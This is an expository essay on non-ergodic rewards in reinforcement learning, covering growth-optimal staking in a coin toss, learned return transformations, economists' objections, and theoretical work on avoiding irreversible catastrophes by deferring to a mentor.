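They then trained PPO again, using the change in the logarithm of wealth as the reward. The median run ended with 5,645 and the mean was 15,883. Those figures fit a constant stake of about a tenth of its wealth, so the agent had learned to win but still staked too little, since a constant stake of a quarter would have given a median of nearly 50,000. In some repetitions, training with transformed returns got stuck on staking nothing.

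The first policy came from an algorithm meant to maximise the mean, but it also had the lower mean in these tests because 100 runs were too few to include its rare successes. Over a million runs, its mean rose to about 48,000. Even that is probably far below its true expected value, since a constant stake of 69 per cent has an expected value above $10^{16}$.

### Why average-reward learning does not help

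The objective of average-reward reinforcement learning still contains an expected value:

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right].$$

For the good-or-bad machine, whose rewards never exceed 1, it makes no difference whether one averages over runs or over time first. In the toss it does. Averaging over runs first gives an expected gain of $100[(1+0.05F)^T - 1]$, which is largest at the full stake for every $T$. This is why Baumann and colleagues say that average-reward learning would choose to stake everything. (Strictly speaking, the limit is infinite for every positive constant stake, so it does not rank them at all.)

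Averaging over time first would rule out ruinous stakes, but it would not identify a quarter as the best stake. In a single run, the average gain per round goes to zero for any constant stake above a half, because the agent can't lose more than its original 100. For any positive stake below a half, it goes to infinity, so a tenth looks as good as a quarter. Preferring the quarter requires a separate decision, which economists question, to judge the agent by its rate of growth.

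### When rewards compound

Baumann and colleagues say that rewards are generally non-ergodic if they depend on the rewards an agent has already collected. Growth in biology and chemistry often has this kind of dependence on the past. Including wealth in the state makes the toss an ordinary Markov decision process again, but wealth can take infinitely many values and its distribution never settles. The theorem that guarantees that the averages agree in a finite unichain therefore does not apply.

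The variance of the total reward can grow without limit even when the average over one long run equals the average over many runs. Baumann and colleagues also give the example of an agent that moves at random between a state with a reward of +1 and a state with a reward of −1. The total typically grows only like the square root of the number of steps, so the average reward per step goes to zero, which is also the expected reward. Baumann and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they argue that this growing variance makes the two averages differ.

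Baumann and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that nobody yet has a principled measure of how non-ergodic the usual test environments are. This makes the experiments below that go beyond gambling hard to interpret.

### Learning a transformation of returns

The logarithm works for the toss because the dynamics are known and simple. Its general name in this literature is an ergodicity transformation, meaning a function of the return whose increments have equal time and ensemble averages. Baumann and colleagues developed a way to learn one from data:

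1. Record the return at every step of a run.
2. Plot the logarithm of the squared change at each step against the current return, and fit a smooth curve. This estimates $v(u)$, the typical squared change when the return is $u$.
3. Compute the transformation $h(x) = \int^x du/\sqrt{v(u)}$, which shrinks changes where they tend to be large and stretches them where they tend to be small.
4. Train an ordinary algorithm with the change in $h$ as its reward.

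For the toss at full stake, the change is either $0.5u$ or $-0.4u$, so $v(u) = 0.205u^2$. The function to integrate is then proportional to $1/u$, and its integral is a multiple of the logarithm, so the method recovers the right answer in principle. With a transformation learned from a single run, PPO reached a median of about 17,500 after 1,000 rounds, higher than with the exact logarithm, although results vary between training runs.

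A transformation of returns has to suit the dynamics of the environment. Researchers in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning often apply an exponential function to returns. When Baumann and colleagues tried its risk-averse version on the toss, the agent always learned to bet nothing. The risk-seeking version produced numbers too large for the computer to handle. Their analysis suggests that the exponential function suits returns that grow logarithmically, but returns in the toss grow exponentially.

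They also tried the method on two standard control tasks, using REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that updates the policy after each complete episode. In cart-pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. They doubled the lengths of the pole and the episode between training and testing, and the transformation improved the results slightly. In reacher, a jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target. After they lengthened one link by half, the agent trained with the transformation still succeeded, while the standard agent scored close to the minimum.

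The reacher result is impressive, but it may have little to do with ergodicity. The agent trained on transformed returns had already done better in training, before anything changed. Baumann and colleagues note that these returns grow linearly, which should make them easier for this kind of algorithm to optimise. A fixed rescaling of the rewards might also have helped, but the experiment did not test one. The averages in the figures cover only five runs per algorithm.

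The method also needs a complete record of returns before it can compute the transformation. For the toss, the researchers got this record by staking everything for a whole run. That does no harm in a simulation, but an agent with only one run would lose nearly all its money before learning how to bet. The transformation also does not account for the agent's state, although the right transformation might depend on it in a more complicated environment.

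### Adding a geometric mean to the objective

Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, avoid learning a transformation and instead add an estimate of long-run growth to the usual objective:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] + \lambda\, G.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $G$ is the growth rate along a single long run, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. They prove that if wealth moves continuously with average return $\mu$ and volatility $\sigma$, its growth rate is $\mu - \sigma^2/2$. This formula approximates the toss well. At full stake the average return is 0.05 and the volatility is 0.45, so the growth rate is about 0.05 − 0.101, a loss of about 5.1 per cent a round. Variance therefore reduces growth even when the average return is positive.

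In most environments nobody knows $\mu$ or $\sigma$, so the algorithm estimates $G$ from recent rewards. It adds up the rewards over $N$ consecutive steps and takes the $N$th root of the total's absolute value, keeping the total's original sign. It then includes the result in a value-learning update.

The square root reduces the influence of rare large gains. The four possible gains from two rounds of the toss, starting from 100 at full stake, are 125, −10, −10 and −64, which average 10.25. Their signed square roots are about 11.2, −3.2, −3.2 and −8, which average about −0.8, so the estimate correctly penalizes staking everything. At a quarter stake the average is about +0.8. But the estimate is highest at a stake of about a third, so it only roughly matches the true growth rate. The estimate also depends on units. Counting wealth in cents instead of dollars multiplies ordinary rewards by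 100 but this two-step estimate by only 10, which changes the balance that $\lambda$ was supposed to set.

Sheng and Baumann tested the algorithm on cart-pole and on Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a simulated spacecraft. Every non-zero $\lambda$ they tried gave better results than $\lambda = 0$ on Lunar Lander, and most did on cart-pole. Baumann and colleagues report a winning policy on the toss at $\lambda = 1$, which drops the expected return entirely.

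Sheng and Baumann describe the rewards in cart-pole as relatively ergodic, so correcting for non-ergodicity probably doesn't explain the improvement there. Compressing large totals may instead help by making learning more stable. The method currently handles only discrete actions and requires tuning both $\lambda$ and $N$. Its theory also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which excludes permanent damage.

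### Training over repeated rounds

Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, change the training episodes rather than the reward. The agent faces the same decision several times within an episode, and its wealth carries over between rounds. They had already tried this with simple tables of values and wanted to know whether neural networks would need it too.

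Their first task offers a safe action that multiplies wealth by 1.2 and a risky one that doubles it or halves it. Let $p$ be the probability of halving. An agent maximising expected wealth should switch to the safe action when

$$0.5p + 2(1-p) = 1.2,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.53$. An agent maximising growth should switch when $0.5^p \times 2^{1-p} = 1.2$, which gives $p \approx 0.37$. The two aims conflict when $p$ is between these values.

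For each setting, the researchers trained 40 deep Q-networks, which are small neural networks that estimate the value of each action. The agents switched close to 0.53 when each episode had one decision, and the switching point moved towards 0.37 when episodes had repeated decisions. The researchers argue that a larger network alone would not have corrected the problem, because the one-round version gives it no information about compounding.

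In the second task, the agent invests a fraction of its wealth in an asset that is equally likely to triple or fall to a fifth of its value. The Kelly stake is 37.5 per cent, whereas maximising expected wealth means investing everything. The agent was an actor-critic, which uses one network to choose the stake and another to predict the result. Verbruggen and colleagues trained 20 agents for each episode length of 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 rounds. Those trained on one round tended to invest all or nothing, while those trained on more rounds came close to the Kelly stake.

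It is surprising that this works, because repetition does not change which policy has the highest expected return. The agent's reward is still its final wealth minus its initial wealth. If the asset multiplies money by $m$ on average, the expected final wealth after $M$ rounds at a fixed stake $f$ is

$$W_0\,[1+f(m-1)]^M,$$

where $W_0$ is the starting wealth. Whenever $m$ is above 1, this is largest at $f = 1$, whatever the number of rounds. Verbruggen and colleagues explain that typical outcomes dominate what the agent actually experiences. At even odds over 20 rounds, nearly two-thirds of the expected wealth at full stake comes from runs with at least 19 wins. Those occur about once in 50,000 episodes, and training lasted 100,000.

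If that explanation is right, the remedy depends on the agent estimating poorly the quantity it is supposed to maximise. An agent with much more data, or one that learned the rules and calculated the expected return, might go back to staking everything. Verbruggen and colleagues did not test this. They also used some unusual settings, such as a learning rate of 0.8 for the Q-networks, which allows very large changes at each update. When they trained a single actor-critic to handle all probabilities of winning, the results still moved towards the Kelly stakes, but training was much harder to stabilise and needed longer games. Learning how wealth develops would also be much harder outside these small gambling problems.

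### The economists' objection

Many economists agree that nobody should stake everything on the toss, but think expected utility theory already explains why. In that theory, people maximise the expected value of how much they care about an outcome, and another dollar can matter less to them as they get richer. Collins, in *Ergodicity economics: a primer*, applies logarithmic utility to the toss. The expected utility of staking 100 is $0.5\ln 150 + 0.5\ln 60 \approx 4.55$, compared with $\ln 100 \approx 4.61$ for refusing, so someone with this utility refuses. Farmer makes the same point in *The Peters Paradox* and calls the logarithm the most common example of such a utility function.

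Proponents of ergodicity economics accept its mathematical connection to expected utility theory. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou (2018) show that a growth-maximising choice can be written as an expected-utility choice, with the ergodicity transformation as the utility function. Economists take this function to describe a person's preferences, whereas Peters derives it from how wealth changes. According to Baumann and colleagues, this makes the approach especially suitable for machines that have no psychology.

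However, growth is not the only reasonable aim. Someone who values wealth by its square root would stake exactly half in the toss, the point at which a typical run breaks even. A more cautious person, who wants to minimize the expected value of one divided by wealth, would stake about an eighth. Each would stake the same fraction every round, however long the game lasted, because each round contributes a separate factor to the result. These two and the person who stakes a quarter face the same toss, but they differ in how much they mind losses compared with gains.

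Doctor, Wakker and Wang criticised Peters's account of expected utility in their 2020 supplement to *Economists' Views on the Ergodicity Problem*. The longest exchange appeared in *Econ Journal Watch* in 2023. In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay (2023) describe ergodicity economics as traditional growth optimisation with a new metaphysical justification. They argue that the approach is always incompatible with expected utility theory, and that any general theory of decisions under uncertainty has to include psychology.

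Eleven researchers, including Hulme, Vanhoyweghen, Peters, Baumann and Verbruggen, responded in the same issue with *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"* (2023). They say that Ford and Kay wrongly assume the theory applies only where no measurable uncertainty remains, and concede that its results would be trivial if that were so. Hulme and colleagues maintain that uncertainty is large where their model operates, and that laboratory experiments have confirmed predictions that differ from those of expected utility.

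The toss supports them on uncertainty. At a quarter stake, the growth rate over 100 rounds has a mean of 0.62 per cent a round and a standard deviation of about 1.1 per cent, and some 31 per cent of runs end below where they started. But this remaining risk also strengthens Ford and Kay's argument about psychology, because someone still has to decide whether a better typical result is worth the chance of a loss, and the dynamics don't determine that choice.

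The predictions differ if the agent instead wins 50 units or loses 40 on each toss, however rich it is. Wealth then changes by addition, and the recommended utility in ergodicity economics is linear. Provided the agent can go into debt, it should accept, since it gains an average of 5 units a round. Someone with 100 units and logarithmic utility who considered only one toss would still refuse, because the possible results are again 150 and 60. A fixed utility function therefore can't reproduce the growth-maximising choice in both games.

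Much then depends on whether people change their behaviour in this way. Lawson's *Expected Growth Criterion* (2022) describes an experiment by Hulme's group that reported strong evidence that people do. According to Lawson, sceptics replied that the group had compared its theory with a static version of expected utility. A fairer comparison would use a version that considers several periods at once, so that a person's willingness to take one gamble could depend on what they expected to happen next.

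Ford, in a separate online discussion, raises a related problem for the view that expected value is right for single gambles and growth is right for repeated ones. Two rounds of the toss are equivalent to one gamble with a 25 per cent chance of losing 64 per cent, a 50 per cent chance of losing 10 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of gaining 125 per cent. Someone who holds this view would accept the gamble as a single bet but refuse it as two rounds, even though the final results are the same. A defender of growth can reasonably answer that it matters whether the winnings will be staked again, but then the recommendation depends on facts about the future that the description of a gamble may leave out.

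For someone designing an agent, who receives the returns and whether they can be pooled matter more than whether people maximise growth. Suppose three agents with independent coins stake everything, then share their wealth equally after each round. A typical run now grows by about 1.6 per cent a round instead of shrinking by 5.1 per cent. As more agents join, the rate approaches the full 5 per cent, so a company that can pool its agents' results has good reason to care about expected returns. Passengers in self-driving cars cannot pool their results, and Baumann and colleagues point out that a driving policy could have a high average return even if half of its journeys were very fast and the other half ended in a crash.

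## Irreversible mistakes and learning with help

An agent that knows the odds of the coin toss can work out a sensible stake before the first round, but most learning agents have to discover the odds by acting. If a single bad action can end the run, the agent may learn about a danger too late to use the knowledge. Several theorists have concluded that such an agent needs help from someone who already knows how to avoid the dangers, and they have tried to prove how much help is enough.

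### The delivery robot

Baumann and colleagues give the example of a robot that earns 100 points for each delivery, minus one point for every time step the trip takes. The direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where there is a 1 per cent chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot for good. The safe route takes 20 steps, so a completed trip earns 90 points by the direct route and 80 by the safe one. Because 1 per cent of direct trips earn nothing, the direct route averages 0.99 × 90 = 89.1 points for a single trip, which makes it look better.

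Baumann and colleagues use the example to show how averages can mislead, since a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely end up destroyed. But the expected total over many trips gives the same warning. The robot completes its $k$th direct trip only if it has survived all $k$, which has probability $0.99^k$, so its expected total over $n$ trips is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} 90\times 0.99^k = 8910\,(1-0.99^n).$$

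The safe route earns $80n$ points in $n$ trips. The direct route is still ahead after 22 trips, by 1,767 points to 1,760, but is behind after 23, by 1,839 to 1,840. The direct route can never earn more than 8,910 points on average, and the safe route passes that total on the 112th trip.

This comparison gives both robots the same number of trips, although a safe trip takes twice as long. In the time one robot needs for $n$ direct trips, the other makes only $n/2$ safe ones and earns $40n$ points. Over equal time, the direct route stays ahead for much longer and falls behind at about 190 direct trips, with 7,590 points to the safe route's 7,600. By then, about 85 per cent of the robots taking the direct route would be gone.

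The mistake is to score each trip separately. Using expected value does no harm here if it covers the whole run. If the robot knows the risk and has a fixed number of trips to make, it maximises its expected total by taking the safe route until the last 11 trips, then switching to the direct route because the remaining trips are worth too little to protect. Heavy discounting can also favour the risky route. If each trip counts for 9 per cent less than the one before, the direct route has the higher expected value even over an endless run.

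All of this assumes that the robot knows the 1 per cent figure. Baumann and colleagues point out that the risk might be different in a small town and a big city, and that a policy chosen for its average performance across both might not be the best in either. The robot would have to learn about the place it is in.

### Why trial and error needs another try

If the robot tried to learn the risk from its own trips, it would need 299 direct trips without an accident to be 95 per cent confident that the risk is below 1 per cent. If the risk is 1 per cent, the robot has only a 5 per cent chance of completing them safely. An accident would be much more informative, but this robot could not use the information. A robot trained in episodes could use it, and so could a company that passed the lesson on to the rest of its fleet.

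In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) argue that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that every error is recoverable. Some theorists reset the agent periodically. Others assume a communicating environment, which has no traps. A less obvious method is to compare the agent only with the best possible performance from its current state. An agent in a trap then counts as successful, because no agent could do better from there.

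Some such assumption is unavoidable for an agent with no prior knowledge and no help. Plaut and colleagues show why with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell beforehand which is which. Swapping the two outcomes gives a world that looks the same at the start, so whatever rule the agent uses, it goes to Hell at least half the time in one of the two worlds.

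Removing resets causes problems even in worlds much milder than this. In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) trained simulated agents over one continuous life and rewarded them only for finishing a task. When the agents had to gather lettuce and carrots to make a salad, they rarely earned a reward and got stuck in the corners. They learned more easily when the ingredients at first appeared nearby, or when ingredients appeared in random places more often. Agents trained without resets in such changeable worlds did better than agents trained with resets, although the researchers tested all of them on the original, static tasks.

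However, an agent stuck in a corner can still walk out. A more dynamic environment helps an agent that is stuck because it has never found a reward, but it doesn't help a destroyed robot.

### Why an agent that must try everything destroys itself

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that it is dangerous to guarantee that an agent will eventually learn to act well in whatever world it finds itself. They consider every computable environment, meaning every world whose probabilities a program could calculate to any desired precision. Such a world can contain traps, change its rules over time or respond to the agent's entire history.

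Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is a weighted average of its expected future rewards, with later rewards discounted, so a value of 1 means the highest possible reward forever. An agent with policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment $\nu$,

$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

with probability 1. Here $h_{<t}$ is everything that has happened before step $t$, $V^\pi_\nu$ is the value the agent achieves from there, and $V^*_\nu$ is the best value anyone could. This is a lenient standard in one respect, because it forgives all past mistakes. It is already well known that agents designed for low regret in worlds without traps will fall into traps if there are any. Cohen and colleagues obtain a similar result from a much weaker demand.

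Their theorem applies to any event, but it is named for the case where the event is the agent's destruction. With probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to bring it about with any fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer bring about its own destruction, because they think a capable agent in the real world would normally have that power. They note that mental hospitals recognise even a pen as a means of self-destruction. The term is a little loaded, since an agent that made itself indestructible would also count as incapacitated.

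The theorem depends on the No Heaven Assumption, under which the agent's value in the true environment does not approach 1. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as it does not get nearly the maximum all the time. Without this assumption, an agent might reach a state so good that no discovery could improve on it, and could then safely stop exploring.

The proof works by showing that the agent has to try everything, over and over. Applied to the delivery robot, it goes like this:

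1. Suppose the robot regularly comes to the point where the routes divide, enters the crowd three times in all, and never does so again.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical except that a fourth trip through the crowd brings the maximum reward forever. If a program can calculate the real world's probabilities, a slightly longer program can calculate this one's.
3. The robot never makes the fourth trip, so it sees exactly the same things in both worlds and acts the same way in both. In the second world, its value stays below 1 even though a value of 1 is available every time it reaches the fork. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the guarantee.
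4. The same argument works for any other number of trips, so the robot must enter the crowd infinitely often. If each trip has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying it, its chance of surviving $N$ trips is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which goes to zero. At 1 per cent a trip, it has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 500.

A similar theorem holds for agents with a weaker guarantee, that their shortfall vanishes on average over time. For these agents, the event either happens or stops being accessible at any regular rate.

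One researcher recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. An asymptotically optimal agent has to keep testing even possibilities that nobody seriously believes in, because its guarantee also covers the worlds in which they are true.

An agent can avoid this by giving up the guarantee and weighing possibilities by how likely they are. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that can always collect a reward of 0.5. A second action gives a reward of 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that the date never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99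 per cent sure that the date will never come. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent sensibly stops.

In a dangerous world, the theorem is therefore a problem only for learners that rule nothing out. An agent that weighs possibilities can stop before it kills itself, but whether it does depends on its initial beliefs. That strengthens the case for warning it in advance, including about dangers to other people, since the theorem covers any event the agent remains able to cause.

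### Letting a mentor do the exploring

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. To learn more, it hands control to a mentor, who chooses the action. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest expected value according to its current beliefs.

Mentee starts with a probability for every computable environment and for each of a set of policies the mentor might be following. It then calculates how far it expects these beliefs to shift if the mentor takes over for one step, two steps and so on. The larger the expected shift, the more likely it is to defer to the mentor. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it has only a finite amount to learn. It therefore can't keep deferring at a fixed rate forever, because it would gain an infinite amount of information.

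The probability of deferring therefore goes to zero. Cohen and colleagues also prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. Both results require the mentor's real policy to be among those Mentee considers. The second also requires discounting that doesn't let the agent look further and further ahead as time passes. The mentor must be trustworthy enough not to cause the disaster, but need not be an expert.

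Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid in which each square had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on, while dispensers elsewhere gave a reward of 1 on 75 per cent of occasions. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps.

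The experiment supports the theory, but under favorable conditions. The mentor knew exactly where every trap was, and all the agents knew from the outset that a square could be empty or contain a wall, a dispenser or a trap. They therefore had to learn where the traps were, but not that traps could exist.

Mentee also has no guarantee of safety. It is as safe as the mentor when it explores, but otherwise it follows its own plans, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong generalisation could lead it to destruction. Its reward guarantee would hold even then, because the guarantee compares Mentee with the mentor starting from wherever Mentee has ended up. Plaut and colleagues object to this forgiving standard.

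Other work on safe exploration also relies on knowledge from outside the run. In the methods that Cohen and colleagues review, the agent may copy an expert, practise in a simulator, take only actions from which it can probably return, or let a teacher intervene at will. Cohen and colleagues think intervention is the better method when the teacher can recognise a dangerous action as it arises. But a teacher may avoid a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions only because it would never occur to them, and might not recognise the danger if the agent began such a sequence. It is then safer to let the teacher choose the actions.

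### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, set out to limit the chance of disaster over a whole run. In each round, the agent sees a situation $x_t$ and either chooses an action or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff $\mu_t$ is the probability of getting through the round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of getting through all $T$ rounds:

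$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

where $y_t$ is the action. The product is much less forgiving than an average. A payoff of 0.999 in every round looks excellent, but over 1,000 rounds it leaves only a 37 per cent chance of survival.

Regret here is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero as runs get longer. The agent never sees the payoffs, since in real life people find out whether a catastrophe happened but not how probable it was.

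To learn anything from the mentor's answers, the agent has to be able to apply them to other situations. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume what they call local generalization. If $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then for any two situations $x$ and $x'$,

$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

Doing in one situation what the mentor would do in another changes the risk by at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the two situations.

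Plaut and colleagues prove that any agent that asks a mentor for help in a vanishing share of rounds can face a world where it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor would be perfectly safe. They divide the possible situations into many small sections and choose the correct action in each one independently, so an answer about one section doesn't help the agent in any other. Each wrong action is only slightly dangerous, but the agent takes many of them. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and $L=1$, a wrong action has on average a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. An agent that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored and guesses wrong in about half of them, so its chance of surviving to the end is well below 1 in 10,000.

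The problem becomes manageable if the mentor's behaviour follows a simple enough pattern. The agent has to know a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and the class has to have a finite VC dimension. This is the largest number of situations to which the policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. For example, rules of the form "brake if the gap is shorter than some fixed distance" have a VC dimension of 1. Situations must also not be too concentrated in any small region. (A stricter condition on the class makes this last requirement unnecessary.)

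The algorithm combines an ordinary learning method with a test of familiarity. The learning method keeps a weight for each candidate policy and occasionally asks the mentor a question at random, then reduces the weights of policies that gave the wrong answer. In each round it proposes an action. The agent then compares the current situation with earlier ones in which it asked the mentor because the case was unfamiliar and the mentor took that same action. If even the most similar one is too different, the agent asks the mentor again. The learning method keeps the number of mistakes low, and the familiarity test limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

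Questions prompted by unfamiliarity become rare because each has one of two results, and neither can happen often. The mentor may disagree with the proposed action, which is rare because the learning method makes few mistakes. Otherwise the mentor agrees, and the surrounding area becomes familiar for that action. A bounded region has room for only so many of these areas. For example, if situations lie along a line of length 1 and the agent treats anything within 0.001 as familiar, about 1,000 answers per action are enough to cover the line.

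As runs get longer, both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question go to zero. An agent with a longer run ahead of it starts with a stricter test of familiarity and asks more questions in total, so the extra risk over the entire run is smaller, but this doesn't mean that the danger fades as the run goes on.

### Earning reward as well as surviving

An agent could avoid catastrophe and still accomplish nothing. Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend the result to worlds with rewards, permanent traps, no resets and infinitely many states. They run the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting point and compare their total rewards. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's total now falls further behind the mentor's at every later step.

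Let $s_t$ be the agent's state at step $t$, $a_t$ its action and $s_t^m$ the mentor's state. The proof splits the agent's shortfall in two by asking what the mentor would have earned in the agent's place:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(s_t^m,\pi^m(s_t^m))-\sum_t r(s_t,\pi^m(s_t))\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(s_t,\pi^m(s_t))-\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The left-hand part is the loss from being in worse states than the mentor, and the right-hand part is the loss from acting worse in the states the agent reaches. A single wrong step can make the agent lose everything it would have earned in the rest of the run, so the total loss can be up to about $T$ times the total excess risk. But the familiarity test makes this risk shrink as runs get longer, so the total loss grows more slowly than $T$ and the average loss per step goes to zero.

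The share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls very slowly when situations have many features. With $n$ features, the settings used in the proof require an average of $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ random questions over $T$ steps. In a run of a million steps, that is about 32,000 questions, or 3 per cent of steps, with one feature and 53 per cent of steps with ten. With ten features, a run would have to last $10^{44}$ steps for the share to fall to 1 per cent. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that giving the agent some data before it starts could considerably reduce the number of questions.

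To get this guarantee, Plaut and colleagues also gave up Mentee's ability to outperform its mentor by making its own plans. Their algorithm learns only to do what the mentor would. Kosoy showed in 2019 that an agent could be safe and still approach the best possible reward, provided the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. That result requires a finite number of states and of hypotheses about the world.

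### What the mentor and the agent have to know

In both papers by Plaut and colleagues, the agent learns from the mentor's answers and never sees a reward. Nobody has to write down in advance what counts as a catastrophe. This partly supports the view that an agent in an irreversible world can do without a complete list of criteria. But the mentor must already know how to act safely when the agent asks, even if nobody has put that knowledge into words.

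The guarantees measure the agent against the mentor, so they are only as good as the mentor. A mentor whose payoff is 0.999 in every round will probably cause a catastrophe within 1,000 rounds, and an agent that does the same has no regret. Plaut and colleagues reply that any high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to abandon an application that has no such mentor. This is reasonable advice for surgery or driving, where people have long experience of what goes wrong, but it would rule out many uses of an agent where nobody has that experience.

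The agent also has to know which situations are alike. Plaut and colleagues discuss spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray, which would normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, an agent that compared only sizes would wrongly treat them as the same case. Plaut and colleagues answer that a better description of the situation would show the two spots to be very different. That is true, but its designer would need to know about the jump. The proof also assumes that the agent measures similarity perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and nobody has built such a detector yet.

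A harder case is a familiar situation with a consequence that is new to everyone. Suppose a medical agent has learned from a doctor to prescribe a certain drug for a common condition, and the drug turns out to cause permanent harm when combined with a new food additive. The patients look the same as before, so the agent has no particular reason to ask the doctor, who would recommend the drug anyway. The agent's regret is zero because the doctor would have caused the same harm.

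The doctor might later read about the additive and stop prescribing the drug. But the proofs assume that the mentor's policy never changes, so they do not show that the agent would find out in time. The agent's occasional random questions might reveal the change, but only after it had prescribed the drug to more patients.

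## Whether designers can foresee what an open world will produce

The drug that becomes harmful because of a new food additive is hard to plan for because nobody has thought of the combination yet. Some machine-learning researchers think that today's methods ignore such surprises, but that better methods could cope with them. Kauffman and his collaborators hold the much stronger view that nobody could list what an open world will produce, even in principle, and that computer programs can never deal with such a world as living things do.

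### Risk and uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight separated risk from uncertainty in 1921. An insurer faces risk. It doesn't know which houses will burn down, but it can set a premium by counting the fires among many similar houses. Uncertainty arises when a situation is so unusual that there are no similar cases to count, according to a passage by Knight quoted on the economics blog *Useful Pages* (2013).

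Lehman and colleagues use "Knightian uncertainty" roughly to mean "unknown unknowns", which is narrower than Knight's own idea. Knight's idea also covers events whose possible outcomes are known, such as a merger that may be unlike any before it but will either go through or not. Cases where nobody has thought of the outcome are harder. Lehman and colleagues quote the economists John Kay and Mervyn King's example of the wheel. Before the wheel existed, nobody could give its invention a probability, because describing the event would have amounted to inventing the wheel. In SUERF's *Radical Uncertainty*, Kay complains that modern finance treats risk, uncertainty and volatility as almost the same thing, and that this has led to policy mistakes.

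The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction, saying that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Lehman and colleagues quote him and reply that a caveman had no basis for estimating the year in which someone would invent the graphics chip, since he had no concept of a computer.

Friedman could answer that the caveman might still give a probability to "something I haven't thought of". That probability can be useful. Lehman and colleagues point out that an aeroplane with spare fuel copes better with many unexpected situations. Suppose the extra fuel costs \$200 a flight, and running out would cost \$10 million. Carrying it is worthwhile if the chance of needing it is above 1 in 50,000. An airline can estimate that chance from past diversions without knowing what will cause the next one.

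The calculation works because very different causes have the same effect, a need for more fuel. It also assumes that surprises will keep happening at about the same rate. If a surprise could have an unfamiliar kind of effect, a probability for "something else" does not help in deciding what to carry.

### Economies whose past does not reveal their future

Paul Davidson brought the word "ergodic" into this debate. He was a leading Post Keynesian, a school of economists who emphasise what John Maynard Keynes wrote about uncertainty. In *What Makes Economists So Sure of Themselves, Anyway?*, Davidson (2012) discusses the "ergodic axiom", his name for the assumption that past data are a reliable guide to the future. Hail explains in *Uncertainty is central to Keynesian economics* that an ergodic system in this sense obeys probability distributions that people could in principle discover, even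 if doing so is too expensive or complicated in practice. Davidson thought the economy has no such fixed distributions, because people's decisions keep changing it.

North used "non-ergodic" in a similar way, for a world of continual novelty in which the lessons of the past may not apply. Both economists were making a claim about the world as well as about what people know. More data helps someone who faces an unknown but fixed distribution, but it helps much less if the distribution changes in ways that earlier data don't reveal.

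The economist Rod O'Donnell objected to treating this as Knight's distinction. According to Voss's (2016) summary of his argument, Knight's concept of risk requires only numerical probabilities, whereas ergodicity requires much stricter conditions. The good-or-bad machine shows that he was right. Its odds are exactly even and everyone knows them, so it involves only risk, but it is non-ergodic because its averages differ. Conversely, a repairable machine with unknown failure rates is ergodic, but a new owner cannot yet give the odds.

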